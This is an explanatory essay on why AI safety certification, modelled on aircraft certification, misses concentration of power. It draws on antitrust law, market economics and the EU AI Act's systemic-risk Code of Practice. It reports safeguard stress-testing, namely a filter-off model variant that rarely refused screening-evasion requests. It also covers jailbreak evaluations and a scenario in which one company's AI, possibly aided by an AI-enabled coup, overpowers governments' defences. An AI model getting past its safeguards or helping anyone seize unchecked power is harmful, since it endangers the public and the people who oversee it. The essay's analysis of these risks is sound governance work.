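# Concentration of power and the limits of AI safety certification

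## What safety certification examines

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations hold economic, institutional or political control, with weak checks on how they use it. People have long worried about this in companies and governments. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the worry, partly because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

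Safety certification addresses a different worry, that a product will hurt people. It is a formal decision that a product meets a standard and may go on sale, based on assurance, which is the evidence from tests, audits and reviews. An AI model could pass every such test and still leave its owner, or a government, with more power than anyone can check. This is mostly because of what certifiers examine, rather than a flaw in the tests. Aircraft are the clearest example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some aircraft certification has been compulsory in the United States since 1926, and that industry leaders championed it because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

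### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Safety certification has five basic steps. Someone names a hazard, chooses a test that would reveal it, and sets a threshold for passing. An assessor then runs the test or checks the results, and an authority can withhold approval if the product falls short. Without that authority, the process produces useful information but not certification.

In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. After the manufacturer has described its aircraft and applied, the FAA sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If the design has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each regulation (by flight test, analysis or simulation,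 for example), and the FAA decides what it will accept before testing begins. FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flights, and the manufacturer corrects any problems. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, only after a final board has verified every requirement. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to keep building the same aircraft.

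Under the federal regulations in the online eCFR, an airworthiness approval certifies that an aircraft "conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation". That finding does not depend on ticket prices or on how many competitors the manufacturer has left.

The system has come under most strain over the assessor's independence. Federal law lets the FAA delegate some of its checks to qualified people outside the agency, including manufacturers' employees, and has allowed such delegation since the 1920s. Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference to the company. The FAA says it has never let companies certify themselves. It says it spent about five years on the MAX and that its own experts tested the flight-control system in flight. The two accounts can be reconciled,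 since a regulator can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on people the manufacturer pays. The FAA evidently saw some danger of that, and since September 2022 it has required companies with delegated powers to investigate and report any interference with the employees who do this work.

### Who judges a merger

When two US airlines want to merge, the FAA is involved because every US airline needs an operating certificate and the merged company must earn a single new one. According to the FAA's *How Does That Work?*, its review includes staff turnover, labour disputes and changes to maintenance programmes, any of which could make flying more dangerous. Other offices handle competition. The Department of Justice examines where the two airlines' routes overlap, and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, separately reviews the new airline's economic authority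 to operate.

Allegiant's purchase of Sun Country, another American leisure airline, went through these offices in 2026. Allegiant announced antitrust clearance from the Justice Department on 16 March (FlightGlobal, 2026). A month later, the Transportation Department allowed the two to operate as separate carriers under one owner, according to Aviation Week's *Allegiant-Sun Country Get DOT Nod, Project Merger Close In Mid-May* (2026). The $1.5 billion deal closed on 13 May, making them one business for antitrust purposes. AirlineGeeks' *Allegiant Completes Acquisition of Sun Country* (2026) reported that they had to keep flying separately until the FAA, which still regulated them as two airlines, issued a single certificate.

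The offices' responsibilities are not entirely separate, because the Transportation Department also judges competition in some cases. AirlineGeeks' *DOT Approves Transfer of Sun Country's Route Authorities* reported that the department let Allegiant use Sun Country's international routes after finding that the two airlines barely overlapped. But none of these officials repeated a flight test as part of their review.

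A merger can also fail on competition alone, even if the airlines have spotless safety records. In 2024 a federal judge blocked JetBlue's $3.8 billion purchase of Spirit Airlines after the Justice Department argued that it would stifle competition and raise fares (Akurati, *Regulatory Framework for Airline Mergers*). *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) gives the American rule that a merger is unlawful if it harms competition in any one market, whatever good it does in others.

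### The same steps for an AI model

AI developers, the companies that train models, have taken over most of the five steps, though they carry out several of them on themselves.

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve developers. Most include cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and about half include AI that automates AI research.

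The two main kinds of test are capability tests, which measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, and safeguard tests, which measure how well its protections hold. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, ran both on OpenAI's flagship model in the autumn of 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes several variants of the same underlying model: one with every production safeguard on, one with the separate filtering software off, and one with no biological safeguards at all. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, though earlier models had tended to refuse them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The fully protected variants had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a back-up layer. The work took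 eighteen days from first access to final report. Certifying the MAX took five years, although the FAA was examining a whole aircraft and SecureBio only one hazard.

The comparison with aviation is weaker for risk thresholds. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, it is rated "High" and the company must add safeguards. If it could open unprecedented routes to such harm, it is rated "Critical" and development must halt until safeguards and security meet a stricter standard. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and launched it on 17 November. A model with either rating can therefore still be released if its safeguards are strong enough, whereas a failed flight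 test would ground an aircraft. Bengio and colleagues add that these frameworks seldom set an explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk, though aviation and nuclear regulators do.

Safeguards can also differ by customer. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk areas such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. An evaluator who tests one configuration learns rather little about the other.

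Developers publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions), false statements and deception of users, and includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers the company's internal use of the model and the threats it planned for. A system card is the closest thing AI has to a compliance file, but the developer writes it and usually nobody has to approve it.

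Third-party audits are meant to correct for that. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between several terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims, and reports whether they are accurate and meet the applicable standards. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out deliberate deception, but this was not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of this work under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds all the power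 over AI oversight.

For now the rules for such audits are loose. *AEF-1*, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets a baseline of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluators. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, the standard does not require access to the development process or to the people who built the system.

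Authority to withhold approval is the least developed step. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking a developer's pre-release decision that a risk was acceptable. Some laws now apply, including the EU AI Act, which has its own category of "systemic risk", but coverage is limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. In the strict sense, most of what happens to AI models today is assurance without certification. SecureBio, for example, could report a weakness, but OpenAI decided what to do about it.

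### The model, its owner, the market and the political system

So far, the thing assessed has been a product with its safeguards. At least three other things could be assessed, and evidence about one is often useless for assessing another.

Safety certification examines, among other things, the organisation that owns the model. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety management and safety culture. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations for Boeing and the FAA, which flight tests alone could hardly have produced. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is the beginnings of something similar for AI. Some accredited certificates under it now cover model development as well as products, according to *Comprehension Audits*.

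Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should focus mainly on the company as a whole. An audit of a developer's best-known product might find it well controlled but miss a riskier model that only the developer's staff use. This is a strong case for looking beyond the model, but their auditors would still be looking for safety and security risks: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Structural risks, which arise as AI reshapes economies and institutions, are "not a design target" of their list, though they say they don't object to auditing those too. Concentration of power seems to be a structural risk, and a company could get top marks in all four of their categories while one person controlled its board.

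In the market, concentration of power depends on whether customers and rivals have alternatives. Evidence of this comes from prices, contracts and the cost of switching supplier, not from more tests on the model.

The political system is the hardest to examine. It includes the people who write the rules for everyone else and the public's means of changing those rules. In a small example from aviation, the FAA notes that Congress directed it, in several successive Acts, to streamline certification and delegate more of the work. This may have been sound engineering policy, or manufacturers may have persuaded Congress to do it. To find out, someone would have to study hearings, donations and meetings with officials.

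### Three forms of power and the law for each

Market dominance is a firm's ability to set terms for customers and rivals because they have few alternatives. It is usually governed by antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, which restricts monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors. Antitrust law deliberately allows some dominance. Size alone is generally legal, and a company can lawfully hold most of a market if it won its customers with a better product.

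Even in a crowded market, a developer's owners and managers may hold a second kind of power, institutional control, which is the authority to decide what the developer builds, whom its systems obey and who may use them. Anthropic exercised this control when it chose partners for Mythos 5. Corporate law determines who can appoint and remove a company's directors, and to whom those directors owe their duties. If a non-profit holds the controlling stake, charity law also matters, because it ties the non-profit's assets to a stated purpose and lets public officials intervene when its trustees stray from that purpose.

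Political influence is the ability to shape elections, laws and officials' decisions through money, access, expertise or persuasion. Election law limits some campaign money and requires disclosure of a larger share. Lobbying law relies mostly on disclosure, so a company may press its case with legislators but has to register and report what it spends. The US Constitution protects much of this activity as speech or petition, so legislators can't restrict it as much as some would like.

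Constitutional law has a larger role when the government is gaining power. It divides authority between the legislature, executive and courts, and gives people rights they can enforce against the state. An official who wanted to use a capable AI system to watch political opponents or evade a court order would face constitutional limits whether or not the system had passed its safety tests. Judges and legislators are responsible for enforcing those limits, and a safety regulator is poorly placed to do so because it is part of the executive.

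## Why a safe model can still concentrate power

The FAA can certify an aircraft without asking who owns the airline that will fly it, because the owner doesn't change how the aircraft flies. A certifier can assess an AI model's safety in much the same way, without asking who controls the company that will deploy it.

1. A test result depends on the model, its safeguards and the conditions of the test.
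2. The power that a model gives someone depends on who owns it, who relies on it and what alternatives those people have.
3. Ownership, reliance and alternatives can change while the model and its safeguards stay as they were.
4. The same test result is therefore compatible with very different distributions of power.

This means that someone can read an entire system card without learning how many close rivals the developer has. The conclusion leaves open whether AI is in fact concentrating power and, if so, whether certifiers should do anything about it.

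There are two objections to step 1, the easiest step to attack, but neither defeats the argument. First, owners choose the safeguards, so a new owner might change them, and the test results would change too. Second, some properties of a model directly affect power. For example, an evaluator could test whether a model would help its developer's chief executive overthrow a government, and a model that refused would be a real obstacle to an AI-enabled coup. But the argument needs only some changes in power that don't affect the test results, and there are many. A company whose model refuses to join a coup can still double its prices because its customers have nowhere else to go.

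### A merger that changes no test result

Imagine a market with four developers, whose shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Competition authorities often summarise a market like this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopolist 10,000.

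Now suppose the two smallest developers merge and keep both models on sale with the same safeguards. The index rises to 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400. (A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab*, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.) An evaluator who tested all four models the day before the deal and again the day after would get the same results, apart from random variation.

The US authorities would probably still object. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The example easily exceeds both thresholds. A separate presumption covers merged firms with more than 30% of the market, so it would not apply to this one, which has exactly 30%. The companies could try to rebut the first presumption with other evidence. The thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the second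 Trump administration has kept, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (2026).

Even a good measure of market concentration, such as this index, captures only part of market dominance and none of institutional control. Customers of the largest developer in the example might be able to switch to a rival in an afternoon, or they might be hospitals and tax offices that have built their systems around its model and would need two years to leave. The index is 3,000 in both cases. It is also 3,000 whether the developer's founder controls every vote or answers to a board that can dismiss him.

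### Why there might be few developers

Governments heard a version of this worry in November 2023 at the UK AI Safety Summit, where the prime minister announced that companies had agreed to testing before release. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, was one of the few people there from civil society. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the voluntary consensus fragile, and asked "safety for whom?" She also warned that data, computing power, talent and capital were becoming concentrated in a handful of companies, and that the push towards ever larger models would increase demand for resources that few companies controlled. She raised these as separate complaints and did not argue that even a perfect testing regime would leave this concentration untouched, but that follows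 fairly directly from what she said.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examined the economic reasons why the market for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, might end up with few suppliers.

Korinek and Vipra's answer starts with costs. Pre-training, in which a developer trains the model on a vast body of data, is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, no matter how many customers use the model. For Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, the computing alone cost an estimated $130 million. Adapting a model to a particular job costs much less, and running it costs very little. In 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which Korinek and Vipra estimated was close to the company's own cost.

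As a rough illustration, suppose a developer had Gemini Ultra's training bill and GPT-4o's running costs. If it sold 13 trillion tokens, it would have to charge $2 per 100,000 tokens to break even, with $1 covering running costs and $1 covering training. If it sold ten times as many, it would have to charge only $1.10. Because of these economies of scale, the smaller seller would need to charge nearly twice as much even if its model were equally good and equally safe. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, edit text and plan holidays, so a developer can spread one training bill over many industries.

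Scarce inputs make entry harder still. Each year for about 15 years, the leading developers roughly quadrupled the compute (computing power) they put into frontier models. High-quality public text is running short, and many websites block the software that collects it. By 2024, 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's. That favours companies that already hold large amounts of private data. Developers can train on text written by other models, but this mostly replaces a shortage of data with a greater need for compute. Researchers like to work where the compute is, so a newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them away.

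User feedback is a weaker force for concentration than one might expect. People's conversations with a chatbot give its developer more training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can even favour a company that is behind, if the returns to extra data shrink quickly enough. ChatGPT users also gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network. Habit may do more to keep customers from switching.

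The more worrying feedback loop seems to be in AI development itself. Developers' staff use AI to write code, so a company with a better internal model can build the next one faster. Its lead then grows unless further progress gets harder quickly enough to cancel the advantage.

None of this makes monopoly certain. Online platforms competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits, and Korinek and Vipra feared the same could happen in AI. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and in 2024 they could not say whether costs or the market would grow faster. *Our latest work*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that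 money presumably pays for serving customers, so the increase overstates the rise in fixed costs, but a newcomer hoping to match Anthropic would still need much more capital than three years ago.

### When everyone relies on the leader

These mechanisms mostly concern prices and customers. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more alarming argument, which concerns physical security. Cotra starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws that an attacker's AI might exploit. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and every army against other armies.

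Such dependence is tolerable while several companies sell comparable systems. In June 2026 Cotra thought that they did, because ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. She worries that AI could speed up AI research enormously. A three-month lead matters little if systems change slowly, but if they make several years' worth of progress in that time, it could leave every rival's AI far too weak to defend against the leader's. Governments that needed protection from the leading company would then have to buy it from that company.

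Power could become concentrated even with aligned models, meaning models that pursue the goals their developers intended. Cotra also worries about misaligned models, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If police and soldiers all rely on an AI that faithfully obeys one company's chief executive, better alignment in this sense makes his power more secure. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

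As Cotra says, the scenario depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. Governments may also be better able to respond than the scenario implies, because they have their own soldiers and know where the data centres are. An official who saw the gap opening could act before the company had built anything dangerous. It is harder to say whether anyone would see it, particularly if the company kept the new system to itself.

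Cotra suggests two remedies, both of which an outside party would verify. Developers would have to sell outsiders any model they used internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. An evaluator could partly verify the second remedy by testing the model, so safety assurance can help there. It can't verify the first that way, because testing the models on sale would not reveal whether the company was withholding others. Cotra is warier of trying to keep several companies evenly matched, because a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

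### How experts rate the risk

A large survey has made it easier to tell how seriously specialists take these concerns. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

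On most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming companies and governments carried on as before, and then assuming they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

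Power centralisation came fourth in average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked third among the five most severe risks by chance of catastrophe, with a confidence interval from about 12% to 25%, but the top four were practically tied. False information was fifth, at 12.8%. Power centralisation ranked higher as a priority. When asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% of all the experts included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

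There is reason for some caution about these numbers. The category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so some respondents may have been thinking about inequality as much as control. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk often give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. They also doubt that the catastrophic outcomes are equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

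In the last column of the table, pragmatic efforts cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by seven points, compared with nine or ten for the other three. Saeri and colleagues attribute the persistence of such risks to economies of scale in compute and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. In their view, technical safeguards on a model can't resolve these problems, and competition policy, labour protections and governance are needed instead. That is close to the argument at the start of this section, but it is their interpretation of the experts' answers, as they did not ask the experts which remedies would work.

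### Existing law as the answer

Someone could accept all of this and still see no problem. If safety tests can't measure power, other institutions can, and their laws for doing so long predate language models. On this view, the gap in certification is a sensible division of labour, like the one in aviation, where the FAA certifies aircraft and the Justice Department enforces antitrust law.

A case from Europe supports that view. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms so that, from January 2026, rival general-purpose AI assistants could no longer use WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left Meta AI as the only assistant on the platform. *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, describes what happened next. Meta readmitted the rivals in March for a fee, which the European Commission provisionally judged to be as bad as the ban. On 9 June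 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigated, because competition in a fast-moving market might disappear before a final decision. It had used that emergency power only once before under the same regulation. Meta said it would appeal. The dispute did not concern the safety of Meta AI, and a competition authority dealt with it within months.

The American record on mergers is much less encouraging. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, examined 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026. The authorities did not sue to block any of them under section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law. Yet the 2023 guidelines let the authorities object when a dominant platform buys a possible future rival, or makes a series of purchases that together threaten competition.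 Snyder found that these grounds applied to many of the deals, including a series of eight AI-related ones by Alphabet.

Snyder does not blame the authorities. A court wants evidence that a merger is likely to do harm, and when a company buys a start-up, most of that evidence doesn't exist yet. Some of the purchases may turn out to be harmless or even good for customers. He would rather rely on monopolisation cases, where a court can examine what a company has already done. The Justice Department won its case over Google's search engine this way, by documenting exclusive contracts that shut out rivals.

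But those cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and won on liability in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive default agreements and ordered Google to share data with qualified rivals, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed, and in July 2026 Goodwin did not expect argument before late in the year. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp after the court counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and has appealed.

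Some deals avoid review. A large company can hire a start-up's founders and main engineers and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and often the parties don't have to report this as an acquisition. Microsoft did roughly this with Inflection AI in 2024, paying $650 million for the licence. Nvidia later agreed to pay $20 billion in a similar arrangement with Groq, a start-up that works on hardware for running AI models, and made no merger filing. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency had begun to examine such deals. By July, according to Goodwin, no US authority had brought a case against one.

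So existing law covers some of the problem, and a safety regulator would probably have handled the WhatsApp dispute worse. But the company in Cotra's scenario would have succeeded by building a better product first, which antitrust law allows. It need not have bought a rival or signed an unfair contract.

### Close rivals and falling prices

Another reply is that the feared concentration of power isn't happening. A company that overcharges in a competitive market loses its customers, and the market for AI models has looked very competitive.

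Spending on generative AI was concentrated in a few companies at the end of 2023. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI had 39% of it, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so the two could fairly be counted as one supplier, which raises the index to at least 4,810. Yet by September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from the two top-ranked models, they preferred the leader's only about 52% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Cotra's description of June 2026, with three companies a few months apart, suggests that the rivalry has lasted.

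AI performance is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites figures showing that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold a year on another. Anyone can download open models for free, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that the best ones small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

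Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that any one developer dominates the market for models now, but they are less reassuring about the future. Prices have fallen for a fixed level of performance, which helps people who are content with last year's model more than those who need the best one, for instance to defend a power grid against a new kind of attack. Low prices can also come before many firms leave the market. In 2024 many observers thought that the leading developers were barely covering their running costs, much as the online platforms once did.

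There is also less competition further down the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four had equal shares of the rest of that 71%, the five together would contribute only about 1,150 points to the index, and the many smaller owners would add little. The market would then not be highly concentrated by the American threshold. The chip market was much more concentrated. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to one estimate from February 2024, though Google now gets around three quarters of its compute from chips it designs itself.

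The leading developers also have not used up the supply of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A well-funded newcomer could therefore find machines to rent.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from a small number of cloud providers. Epoch AI names Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main ones. Both have also invested in Anthropic, and Google sells models that compete with Claude. A customer unhappy with Anthropic can switch to OpenAI or Google fairly quickly, but Anthropic would find it much harder to stop using Google's cloud.

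## The European Union's list of systemic risks

The European Union's AI safety law, the AI Act of 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to look for risks to society as a whole, which sounds broad enough to include concentration of power. The official guidance for those developers has listed concentration of power as an example since July 2025, but they still decide for themselves whether the risk applies to their models.

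### Certified systems and uncertified models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished application, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a model is what the application runs on. The rules for "high-risk" systems resemble aircraft certification. Before selling one, a company must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which for many systems it can do itself, and attach the CE mark, which is also found on toys and kettles. Legislators have postponed most of these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

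These rules would do little about concentrated power anyway, because a company has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information, as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, noted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). For example, redesigning a recruitment tool can make it less biased but will not usually give customers a second supplier.

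Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A general-purpose model is presumed to fall in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. General-purpose models do not undergo a conformity assessment or receive a certificate.

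The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, attributes this to the youth of AI safety as a field, the small number of developers with the necessary expertise, and the need for the duties to apply within a year of the Act. Signing the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it isn't conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't sign must satisfy Article 55 by other means. In either case, a model doesn't need approval before it goes on sale.

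### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has three features:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
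3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a developer to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers.

Recital 110, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties, adds examples of systemic risks, including harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security. It does not mention concentration of power, but its examples are not exhaustive.

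One can easily argue that concentration of power affects society as a whole, and that dependence on one model can spread from company to company. It is harder to say whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A merger between two small developers would not meet that criterion, since firms in any industry can merge. Cotra's scenario, in which one company's AI overwhelms everyone else's defences, would meet it, because it could happen only with an extremely capable model. A hospital that can't leave its supplier is an intermediate case, because its dependence has more to do with how long ago it signed the contract than with how capable the model is.

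The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) seems to cover power that comes from what frontier models can do, and to leave out most of the power that comes from ownership, contracts or habit. It mentions reach as well as capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of how many people use it. But under the definition, reach is one way for a risk to affect the market, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

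### Four versions of the list

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. They published three drafts before the final text and changed the list of risks every time.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Democratic processes | Economic security | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Optional | Optional | Absent |
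| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Additional risk to consider | Only "economic stability", to consider | Absent, though reliance on a few models is listed |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | For "potential consideration" | Only "financial system stability", for potential consideration | Absent |
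| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Example to draw upon | Example to draw upon | Example to draw upon |

Under Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories "will treat" six risks as systemic and "may identify" others. For these additional risks, Measure 6.1 suggests considering democratic processes, "public and economic security" and society as a whole, among other things. One of the six required risks, persuasion and manipulation, includes election interference as an example.

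A month later, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closer to addressing concentration of power. Section 3.3 covers single points of failure caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The experts presented this as a reliability problem, in which a widely used model might break, and did not discuss its owner's power over the people relying on it. They also seem not to have settled how binding the additional risks were. Signatories "commit to considering" them in section 3.3 but are only "invited to draw from" them in Commitment 7. One consideration in choosing the mandatory risks was whether developers could meaningfully assess them, which counts against any risk that arises mostly outside the model.

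By Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the mandatory list had shrunk to four risks. Discrimination moved to Appendix 1.2, "Other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included risks to democratic processes and financial stability. The draft no longer listed reliance on a few models, or explicitly mentioned election interference under manipulation. Measure II.3.1 required signatories to select a further risk if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is slightly unfair to call the appendix the optional list, as people often do. But the developer judged whether a risk met both conditions. The experts wrote that some of the risks they had removed from the mandatory list were serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, and named the Digital Markets Act among the alternatives.

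Concentration of power first appears in the final text of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk from Article 3(65), then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list. The examples include economic security, democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power". Appendix 1.4 lists the four mandatory risks, among them harmful manipulation, which now includes capabilities that could undermine democratic processes. Signatories must therefore compile a list of risks, but concentration of power is only an example of what it might include. The Code does not define the term, so a developer could take it to mean the developer's own power, a government's, or that of a customer who uses the model to seize control.

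### From identification to the AI Office

Suppose a new model speeds up its developer's research so much that rivals will soon fall far behind. European governments would then have only one good supplier of AI for cyber defence. This is a milder version of Cotra's scenario. Among forms of concentration of power, it is about as strong a candidate for a systemic risk as any, because it depends on what the model can do.

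Under the final Code, the developer must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. It first lists the risks that might be systemic, using the five types, the examples and any relevant information from the AI Office. Concentration of power ought to be on this list. The developer then examines where each risk comes from. The Code's catalogue of possible sources includes a model's ability to automate AI research and its number of business users, both of which are relevant to concentration of power. The catalogue does not mention who owns the developer or controls its board, but it is not exhaustive.

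The developer then decides whether the risk is systemic. It could reasonably conclude that it is, or it could dismiss the risk because rivals will probably catch up or because governments are free to choose another supplier. It has no such choice about cyber offence or the other three mandatory risks. The AI Office would at least learn of the decision, because the developer has to describe how it identified risks of all five types.

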